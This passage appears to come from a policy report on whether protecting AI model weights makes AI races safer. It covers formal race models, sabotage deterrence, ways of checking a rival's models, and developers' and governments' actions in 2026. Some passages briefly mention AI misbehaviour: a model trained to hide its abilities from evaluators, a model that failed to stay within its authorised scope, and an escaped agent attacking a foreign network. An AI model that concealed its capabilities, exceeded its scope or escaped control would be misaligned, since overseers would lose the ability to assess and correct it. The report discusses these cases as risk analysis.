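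The lead *D* is measured as a fraction of the time a team would save by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions take 20 months (an invented figure), a four-month lead is a *D* of 0.2. In the earlier example, protection raised the expected lead from 3.4 months to 6.1, after subtracting the leader's slowdown. With *e* = 0.8 and 20 months of precautions, that raises the leader's safety from about 0.21 to 0.38. If full precautions took only four months, even the 3.4-month lead would be enough for complete safety, so more protection against theft would not make the leader any more careful.

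More teams make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. With *e* = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 67 per cent probability of disaster for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

### Adding security

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss theft. The following extension to security is not from their paper, and its numbers are invented.

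Security lengthens the lead, so it raises *D*. It may also raise *e*, because losing is worse for a rival that can no longer copy the winner's model. Suppose losing is as bad as a disaster for a rival that cannot copy the model, and harmless for one that can. Then *e* is 0.5 if the rival has an even chance of stealing the model after losing, and 1 if theft is impossible.

If perfect security also raises *D* from 0.2 to 0.3, the leader's safety falls from 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 to 0.3 / 1 = 0.3, and the probability of disaster rises from 60 to 70 per cent, even though the lead is 50 per cent longer. Security that only halves the chance of theft, to one in four, makes *e* 0.75. If it still raised *D* to 0.3, safety would stay at 0.4.

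The leader's safety for other combinations is:

| Lead *D* | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.6 | *e* = 0.75 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

In general, if security changes the lead from *D*₀ to *D*₁ and enmity from *e*₀ to *e*₁, it raises the risk when

*e*₁ / *e*₀ > *D*₁ / *D*₀ and *D*₁ < *e*₁

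In other words, enmity has to grow by a larger proportion than the lead, and the new lead has to be too short for complete safety. Since *e* cannot exceed 1 in this model, security can do this kind of harm only if enmity has room to grow. If *e* is already 0.8, it can rise by at most a quarter, so any security that lengthens the lead by more than a quarter makes the race safer. The danger is greatest between rivals who are fairly relaxed about losing because they expect to catch up by copying. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of *e* above 1, which would describe rivals who prefer a disaster to the other side's success.)

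Whether *e* would rise is disputed. *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that secure weights make winning more valuable and losing worse. The post presents this as one plausible effect, and does not claim that it is likely or that security does harm overall. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying shortens the leader's lead and probably also increases enmity between the competitors. If so, preventing spying would help by preserving the lead and limiting enmity.

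Both arguments can be right, because they concern different sources of enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish existing hostility from the harm that losing would do to a country's security. Catching fewer spies might reduce hostility, while removing the chance to copy increases the harm from losing. The formula uses only the sum of the two. That sum is unlikely to rise much if the rival is short of chips, since a stolen model would not have made up for losing anyway. But the earlier estimates showed that preventing theft by such a rival also lengthens the lead less.

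### Sharing everything

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares complete security with the opposite extreme, publishing all research immediately. It considers three equally capable companies that each decide how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three. Going slower gives safety research more time.

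When each company keeps its findings to itself, all three race, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common speed limit that maximises their joint profits would lower it to about 6 per cent. Gan shows that complete and immediate publication would make the companies slow down to that pace without a rule, because no company could get ahead of the others and each company's research would add to a danger it shares in full.

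The 75 per cent figure is an assumption from a scenario, and Gan chose the other inputs so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The direction of the result is more informative than its size. The probability of catastrophe also depends heavily on how much a head start counts. In the basic case, a company a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize. The probability of catastrophe would be 49 per cent if a head start counted for half as much, and 81 per cent if it counted for twice as much. Security that makes a head start last longer could therefore make equally matched companies race harder.

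Leaving weights unprotected would not necessarily bring the benefits of open publication, because a thief takes the leader's work without sharing its own, and usually gets it after a delay. Gan notes that delaying publication or keeping some company research private would restore part of the race, and that the model leaves out foreign rivals who could read the published findings. In terms of *D* / *e*, full sharing removes the lead and most of the reason to want one, whereas theft may remove much of the lead while leaving the rivalry intact.

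### Followers who take risks of their own

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careless follower does no harm unless it wins. A longer lead therefore makes the race safer or leaves the risk unchanged, if enmity stays the same. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows that this need not hold if the follower can also use its technology.

Stafford and colleagues model two countries whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance, from level 1 to level 3. In each period, each country can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or, from level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely both to win the contest and to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, with *e* between 0 and 1. Where the model allows several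 outcomes, they examine the least dangerous one.

They compare a race between two countries at level 2 with a race in which one has fallen back to level 1. If enmity is moderate, or if the follower's technology has little chance of working, the follower waits, and the gap makes the race safer. If enmity is high and the technology has a reasonable chance of working, the follower deploys it without understanding it well. The race is then more dangerous than a tie, because two tied countries could deploy equally capable technology more safely. The leader may also act sooner, to win before the follower causes a disaster.

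Under the conditions of the paper's main result, enmity and the chance that the follower's technology settles the contest matter only through their product. An enmity of 0.9 with a 10 per cent chance gives the same product, 0.09, as an enmity of 0.6 with a 15 per cent chance. Security could increase this product by raising enmity, even if it did not affect the follower's technology.

Moderate security could therefore be worse than either very little or a great deal. It might leave a previously equal rival behind but still able to gamble, while a much longer lead might persuade the rival to give up. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it cannot be used to estimate how many months separate these cases. Stafford and colleagues also warn against using their results to justify manipulating the gap between great powers, because reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying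 may work better.

There is some experimental evidence of the danger from followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind were more likely to choose it, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. A government or company, with advisers and far more at stake, may behave differently from people playing a game.

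### What rivals know about each other

The formula *D* / *e* assumes that both teams know the size of the lead. Strong security makes this less realistic, because a developer that keeps its best models and research secret also hides how good they are. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the risk for three levels of knowledge. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and µ. A larger µ means capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

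| µ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. But a company can test its own models, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. The danger comes from close races when teams know both capabilities, and from teams that know they are weak and fear the other is stronger when each knows only its own. Secrecy can therefore increase or reduce the risk, depending on µ and *e*.

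Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to their model of the race, so the team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. A number they call decisiveness sets how much more likely. With a score advantage of 0.1, a team wins 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 88 per cent if it is 20. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that cuts corners on safety is more likely to win by doing so.

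Decisiveness also changes the effect of secrecy. In the main numerical example, with an enmity of 0.9, hidden capabilities are more dangerous than known ones when decisiveness is below about 6, and less dangerous above that. If luck matters a lot, a follower that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks, but one that has to guess may take them unnecessarily. If a tiny advantage settles the race, the greater danger is that two close rivals know how close they are.

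Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion and researchers know more about what works. If that is right, secrecy is more harmful early in a race than late. The idea is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured decisiveness and developers disagree about how close they are to advanced AI.

Secrecy does further harm when rivals can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they advance at any moment. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge. Both companies can benefit from pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety knowledge, if each expects the other to do the same.

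Whether the companies pace themselves depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety knowledge. In one example, where safety knowledge grows at half the companies' top speed, they cannot sustain pacing if the risk is below 0.5 on the model's scale. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, a permanent race is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

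Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that rivals see a new model only some time after its developer builds it. When the risk is in the middle range and does not grow as a company gets further ahead, companies keep pacing only if this delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a company build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. The delay makes no difference if the risk is so low that the companies would not pace anyway, or so high that they would pace even without seeing each other's latest work.

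A developer can keep a model's weights behind a tight limit on outgoing data and still let outsiders test the model and publish the results, as METR did in its assessment of four companies. This would preserve most of the protection against theft while shortening the delay that worries Fudenberg and Koh. The risk is that two close rivals also learn from the results how close they are.

### The assumptions that matter most

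The assumption of a single winner probably matters most, because dropping it can reverse the result. Theft creates a second owner of the winning model, who may also cause a disaster. In the example with *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety was 0.4 and a rival had an even chance of stealing the model. Suppose the thief's copy is also safe with probability 0.4, independently of the original. The chance of avoiding any disaster is then 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 28 per cent. With perfect security it is 30 per cent, so perfect security is now slightly safer, even though it makes the leader less careful. This calculation assumes the leader's safety stays at 0.4, but the leader might choose a different level if it expected a theft. The calculation also exaggerates the extra danger if the copy would fail only where the original fails. But a thief could make the copy much more dangerous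 than the original by removing the model's safety training.

Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a related case where overall safety depends on both the winner's and the loser's precautions, so each team benefits less from its own care. If both teams' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless it would have chosen complete safety in that case).

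In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions also always slow a developer down. A long test before release does, but some precautions can improve the AI, such as Anthropic's repairs to its training tasks in April 2026. A developer doesn't need a lead for precautions that improve the AI enough to make up for the time they take, so a longer lead helps only with the rest.

Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster by making a risky technology just safe enough to use. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, one country starts ahead and enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most capable available version carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent, both countries can hold back until the technology is completely safe or use only the weaker version. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most capable version at every stage. An improvement from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore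 make a disaster more likely overall. If security gives the leader more time for safety research, small improvements may not be enough to reduce the overall risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about waiting. It argues that because a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally, the size of the potential harm cancels out when each decides whether to wait, and the decision depends on the fear of being beaten. If that were right, a longer lead would help only by reducing this fear. But the argument holds only if the danger is the same whether or not a competitor waits. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can instead reduce the danger by taking more care, so the harm does not cancel out.

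Armstrong and colleagues' formula does not include bargaining, although they suggest that teams could lower enmity by sharing discoveries or merging their projects. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives two countries the option of a moratorium and argues that self-interest could lead them to choose it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can restrain themselves without a formal agreement. A leader may pause until its follower catches up, after which both advance at a safe pace. The leader gives up the lead that security protected, but its rival then has less reason to race. A leader that is too far ahead of safety knowledge, however, prefers to keep racing.

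Security could also make a pact between the leader and a follower easier to reach. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. They find that it can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. But a follower that can steal the discoveries has little reason to give anything up for them, so the leader has to secure them first.

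## Judging how rivals and leaders would react

In the race model, better protection makes a disaster less likely unless it raises enmity by a larger proportion than it lengthens the lead. We cannot learn from the model how much enmity would rise in practice, or whether a leader would spend the extra months on safety. Both depend on how companies and governments behave, and people who want AI development to go safely disagree about them.

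### The case that protection allows caution

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the best-known argument for security. He expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems can do AI research. If China stole such a system, it could start the same acceleration, even from far behind. The United States would then have to hurry through the most dangerous stage of development to avoid losing. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety work, while one to two months leaves none.

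He also answers the objection that security slows research. If every American company accepted a 10 per cent slowdown, he argues, the country would still have nine tenths of its progress as an advantage over China, but if thieves took everything at once it would have none. This comparison is too favourable to security, because a thief who is short of chips does not catch up completely. But a 10 per cent slowdown was also usually worth accepting in the earlier estimates, except against a rival only a few months behind.

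In an online debate among people who work on AI safety, one participant argued that tightening security after a major theft can come too late to prevent a race. Suppose a company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and China steals it. The American government then imposes strict security on the company. Later models are safe from theft, but Chinese research has already sped up, so the United States races towards much more powerful systems to stay ahead. If strong security had been in place before the theft, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position.

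Another participant gave a numerical example. A leader has a model that can do 90 per cent of AI research. The leader expects to need two more generations of models to reach superintelligence, at four months each, though each could take up to eight. A rival has a fifth of the leader's computing power. With a stolen copy of the model, the rival would probably need 20 months per generation, but the leader cannot rule out its needing only five. The leader therefore has to consider that the rival might reach superintelligence in 10 months while the leader takes 16.

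Without the theft, the rival would need at least another 12 months to build a similar model, so it could not finish in less than 22. The leader could then spend half its computing power on safety, or use the time to negotiate. (The participant gave 5 and 17 months instead of 10 and 22, apparently counting only one of the rival's two generations.)

This assumes the leader wants to use the time well. The participant expected public pressure to help if people knew what was happening. They worried much more about a leader working in secret, who might use the time to seize power.

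### The case that protection makes rivals race

The opposing argument is that winning is worth more, and losing is worse, if nobody can copy the winner's model (see the discussion of enmity). One participant in the online debate added that countries and companies might be less eager to build very advanced AI if they expected rivals to catch up almost immediately.

There is little sign of this effect so far. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown enormously since 2023, even though no leading company has shown that it could keep out a determined state. Companies can earn money from a model before anyone steals it. The effect might be larger for a government that wanted AI mainly for a lasting military advantage.

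Aschenbrenner's own argument also weakens this objection. He believes that even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. If both governments already believe this, they see losing as close to a disaster, and protecting the weights can hardly make them more hostile. The objection is stronger if China currently expects to catch up by copying.

A different argument, which may be harder to answer, is that countries can race faster when they don't know how advanced their rivals are. Suppose two countries are level, but each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is far ahead. If falling behind would be terrible, each will work faster in case it is behind. Each then sees the other speeding up, becomes more worried, and speeds up again. Spies who could look at the rival's best model would discover that the two countries were level. The participant who made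 this argument compared seeing a rival's model to knowing how many nuclear weapons an opponent has, and thought the best outcome might be for major powers to have access to each other's models.

Others replied that stealing a model differs from counting an opponent's warheads because the spy's country gets the model itself as well as the information. The stolen model can also speed up the thief's research, so more of the world's chips would be used to develop the next dangerous system. The defender of theft accepted this as an important argument against spreading models, but still thought that differences in computing power would stop the thief from becoming an equal competitor.

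He also thought that knowing what a rival has was more beneficial than making the prize less valuable. A leader could therefore address most of his argument by giving its rival reliable information about its models while keeping the weights secret. The danger of sabotage gives both sides another reason to want this information.

### Sabotage

A rival that cannot steal a model may try to stop the leader from finishing it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. Threatened states would first sabotage the project covertly. If that failed,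 they could attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Each country would know this and so hold back from trying to win outright.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates two claims that critics often confuse. The first is that states will sabotage each other's projects. The second is that the threat of sabotage offers the safest route to superintelligence, because it would make the United States and China advance slowly together. Someone who accepts only the first claim has good reason to want strong security, since it protects against sabotage, but someone who accepts both has to worry that strong security will remove the threat that keeps the leader slow.

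Most protection against theft also hinders sabotage. An isolated network, signed code and careful vetting keep out spies who want to corrupt a training run as well as those who want to copy the trained model. These measures don't stop missiles, so a country that could once have secretly ruined a few weeks of a rival's training would have to either do nothing or start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

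Security can also affect when a rival attacks. Take an invented example in which China thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an American project threatens its survival. Stopping such a threat is worth 100 to China. An act of sabotage works 60 per cent of the time and costs China 20 in retaliation, whether or not it works. Attacking now is therefore worth

0.4 × 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 4

If China waits until it knows whether the project is a threat, and attacks only if it is, its plan is worth

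0.4 × (0.6 × 100 − 20) = 16

so it does better to wait. Now suppose the project will soon move to an SL5 site, where sabotage would work only 10 per cent of the time. A later attack would gain 10 on average and cost 20, so China would never make it. Waiting is now worth nothing, and China does better to attack before the move.

If the project had already been at the SL5 site before China began to fear it, sabotage would never have been worthwhile. The dangerous period is when a rival already fears the project and can see that its chance to interfere is ending. This is another reason to build secure sites early. It also makes the SL5 Task Force's aim of switching on the protection within six months more valuable, since that would give a rival less time to act.

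In the example, China waits because it expects to find out whether the project is dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a rival could find this out. Satellites and trade records can reveal data centres and chips, but not a new method that makes much better use of them, which is why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress might also come too quickly for a rival to react, and it may be spread over many companies and sites.

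A government could miss a rival's breakthrough or raise a false alarm. In one hypothetical example from AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They order sabotage, and China retaliates.

AI Frontiers also points out that a spy placed to watch a rival's progress can steal its secrets. A country therefore cannot easily allow the spying that deterrence needs while stopping the spying that shortens its lead. Strong security makes this conflict worse. A developer that also follows Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' advice for protecting algorithmic insights against capable states hides the methods that a worried rival most wants to know about.

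*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, states that deterrence requires a level of AI progress that outsiders can recognise and at which they can still stop a project before it produces such a system. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

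These objections are better reasons not to rely on sabotage than not to expect it. A frightened government with poor information might still attack, but would be more likely to attack the wrong project or act too soon. In the example, if China would learn nothing by waiting, it has no reason to wait, and an immediate attack is still worth 4. Better information could therefore reduce the danger of sabotage even for a leader who does not intend to be deterred.

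### Reassuring a rival without handing over the model

A leader could give a rival such information in three main ways:

| Method | What the rival can learn | What remains doubtful | What the leader risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at data centres | How many chips there are and roughly what they are doing | Whether a new method needs few chips | Spies among the inspectors |
| Evaluators inside the company | What its best internal models can do | Whether they are independent and see everything | Insights they remember after they leave |
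| Limited access to a model | What that model can do | Whether it is the strongest one, working at its best | Answers the rival can use for distillation |

A participant in the online debate proposed limited access to the leader's models, to gain the benefits of transparency without giving up security. Another replied that a rival could not easily tell whether it was using the leader's most powerful model, because the leader might connect it to last year's model or deliberately weaken the current one. This worry is realistic because developers can already switch suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them.

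The controls that developers use inside their own companies suggest a partial answer:

1. The leader gives the rival the hash of its best model's weights, which does not reveal the weights themselves.
2. Secure hardware attests that the answers the rival receives come from a file with that hash.
3. Inspectors compare the chip-hours used with the training runs the leader has declared, to look for signs of a stronger model that the leader is hiding.
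4. Evaluators choose their own tests and may train a copy further inside the leader's building, to bring out abilities that the leader has suppressed.

The first two steps can show that the rival is dealing with a particular model, but not that this model is the best one. The third would probably reveal a large secret training run, but probably not a modest one that used a much better method. China might also not trust an attestation signed by an American chip, and might insist on hardware that experts from both countries had inspected. In the fourth step, a model trained to hide its abilities might keep hiding them, and evaluators might need weeks to be confident that it wasn't doing so.

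The rival would need far fewer answers to test a model than to distil it. A test of 10,000 questions would involve less than a thousandth as many exchanges as MiniMax allegedly extracted from Claude, so a strict cap on questions could limit how much the rival could distil. But the rival would need to choose the questions freely, or the leader could prepare for them.

Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and he wants the law to require this of every leading developer. These evaluators mainly reassure the American public. The Chinese government may not believe people an American company has let in. It would have more reason to trust evaluators from a body that both countries had chosen. But the company would then have to give insider access to people China had helped to select,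 which would be hard to reconcile with SL5.

### Rivals at home and abroad

Aschenbrenner's argument is about a race between countries, but a company deciding how much testing to do also has to consider its competitors at home. If a Chinese company steals OpenAI's weights, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic or Google doesn't change. American companies learn from one another mostly through published research, products, and staff who change jobs, and protecting the weights affects none of these.

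The time a company can spend on caution without being overtaken by anyone is therefore

usable lead = min(*H*, *F*)

where *H* is its lead over the nearest competitor at home and *F* is its lead over the nearest one abroad. In the earlier example, protection raised the net lead over a foreign rival from 3.4 months to 6.1. If the company is only one month ahead of its nearest American competitor, its usable lead is one month in both cases.

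If the American companies all slowed down together, *H* would no longer matter, and they could use all the time gained from security. Without such an agreement, extra months over China allow little extra caution. An agreement also needs protection against foreign theft, because otherwise the companies have only a short time before a foreign thief catches up.

Companies and states also differ in what they expect to happen if they lose. A company that comes second loses customers and prestige, but it can usually stay in business and hire some of the winner's staff. A government may fear for its country's independence. Security is therefore more likely to provoke sabotage between states than between companies. Companies are also easier to restrain, because they and their competitors are subject to the same laws.

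### How leaders used their leads in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the clearest statement by a company that a longer lead would make it more careful. But that situation may never arise, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant.

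In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and governments to slow AI development, and on 30 November he announced further steps. The company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It is also delaying one large training run by six weeks, and will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

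These steps use up little of a lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He estimates that the 14-day wait would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland thinks this would postpone automated research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

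The release pause may cost Anthropic revenue without slowing its research. A model that stays inside the company can still help to build the next one, and outsiders cannot distil it or see how good it is. If Anthropic continues its research without releasing models, its real lead could grow and its rivals would know less about it. Embedded evaluators who publish what they find would reduce this problem.

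Delaying automated research by two months would use about as much time as protection added to the lead in the example, which was 2.7 months. If that delay is enough for the necessary safety work, security can provide the time. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Epoch AI put the average gap between the two countries' public models at seven months. Protection against theft can preserve a gap of that size but cannot extend it to years, so in Lifland's view its main use is to give the United States time and a strong position to negotiate. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, seek a slowdown agreement with China, and resume only if China refuses.

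Amodei also claims that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though the pauses of 2026 partly support his claim. He accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can also lead others to adopt safer practices. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also encourages other companies to race, and that the standards it sets are still far too low.

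OpenAI and Meta also held models back. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

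OpenAI acted on bad test results, and much of the autumn's caution followed the summer's break-ins. None of these companies slowed down because its lead had grown, and Meta delayed a model although it was not ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies will evidently accept a delay of weeks without a long lead when they can see a specific danger. It is less certain that they would accept a delay of many months when they see no such danger. The events of 2026 don't show whether a long lead would make them willing to, because no company had one over its nearest American competitor.

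The American government has mostly wanted to keep its lead. In September, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States had to be careful with the technology but opposed global regulation "or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his administration's name for AI), as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Anthropic also wants democracies to keep their lead. In a 2026 paper on competition with China, it credited American export controls with helping to preserve a large advantage in computing power, and argued against making it easier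 for China to catch up.

The government has nevertheless begun to talk to China. In September the two countries agreed to hold regular discussions on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in whether they call the subject SI or AI. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

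Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The countries still disagree about AI chips and export controls (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

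The incident channel could prevent some false alarms. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese network, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But neither country has announced that it will let the other inspect its data centres or test its unreleased models. A government that fears a hidden breakthrough will still have to rely mainly on its spies, who will be able to find out less as developers' security improves.
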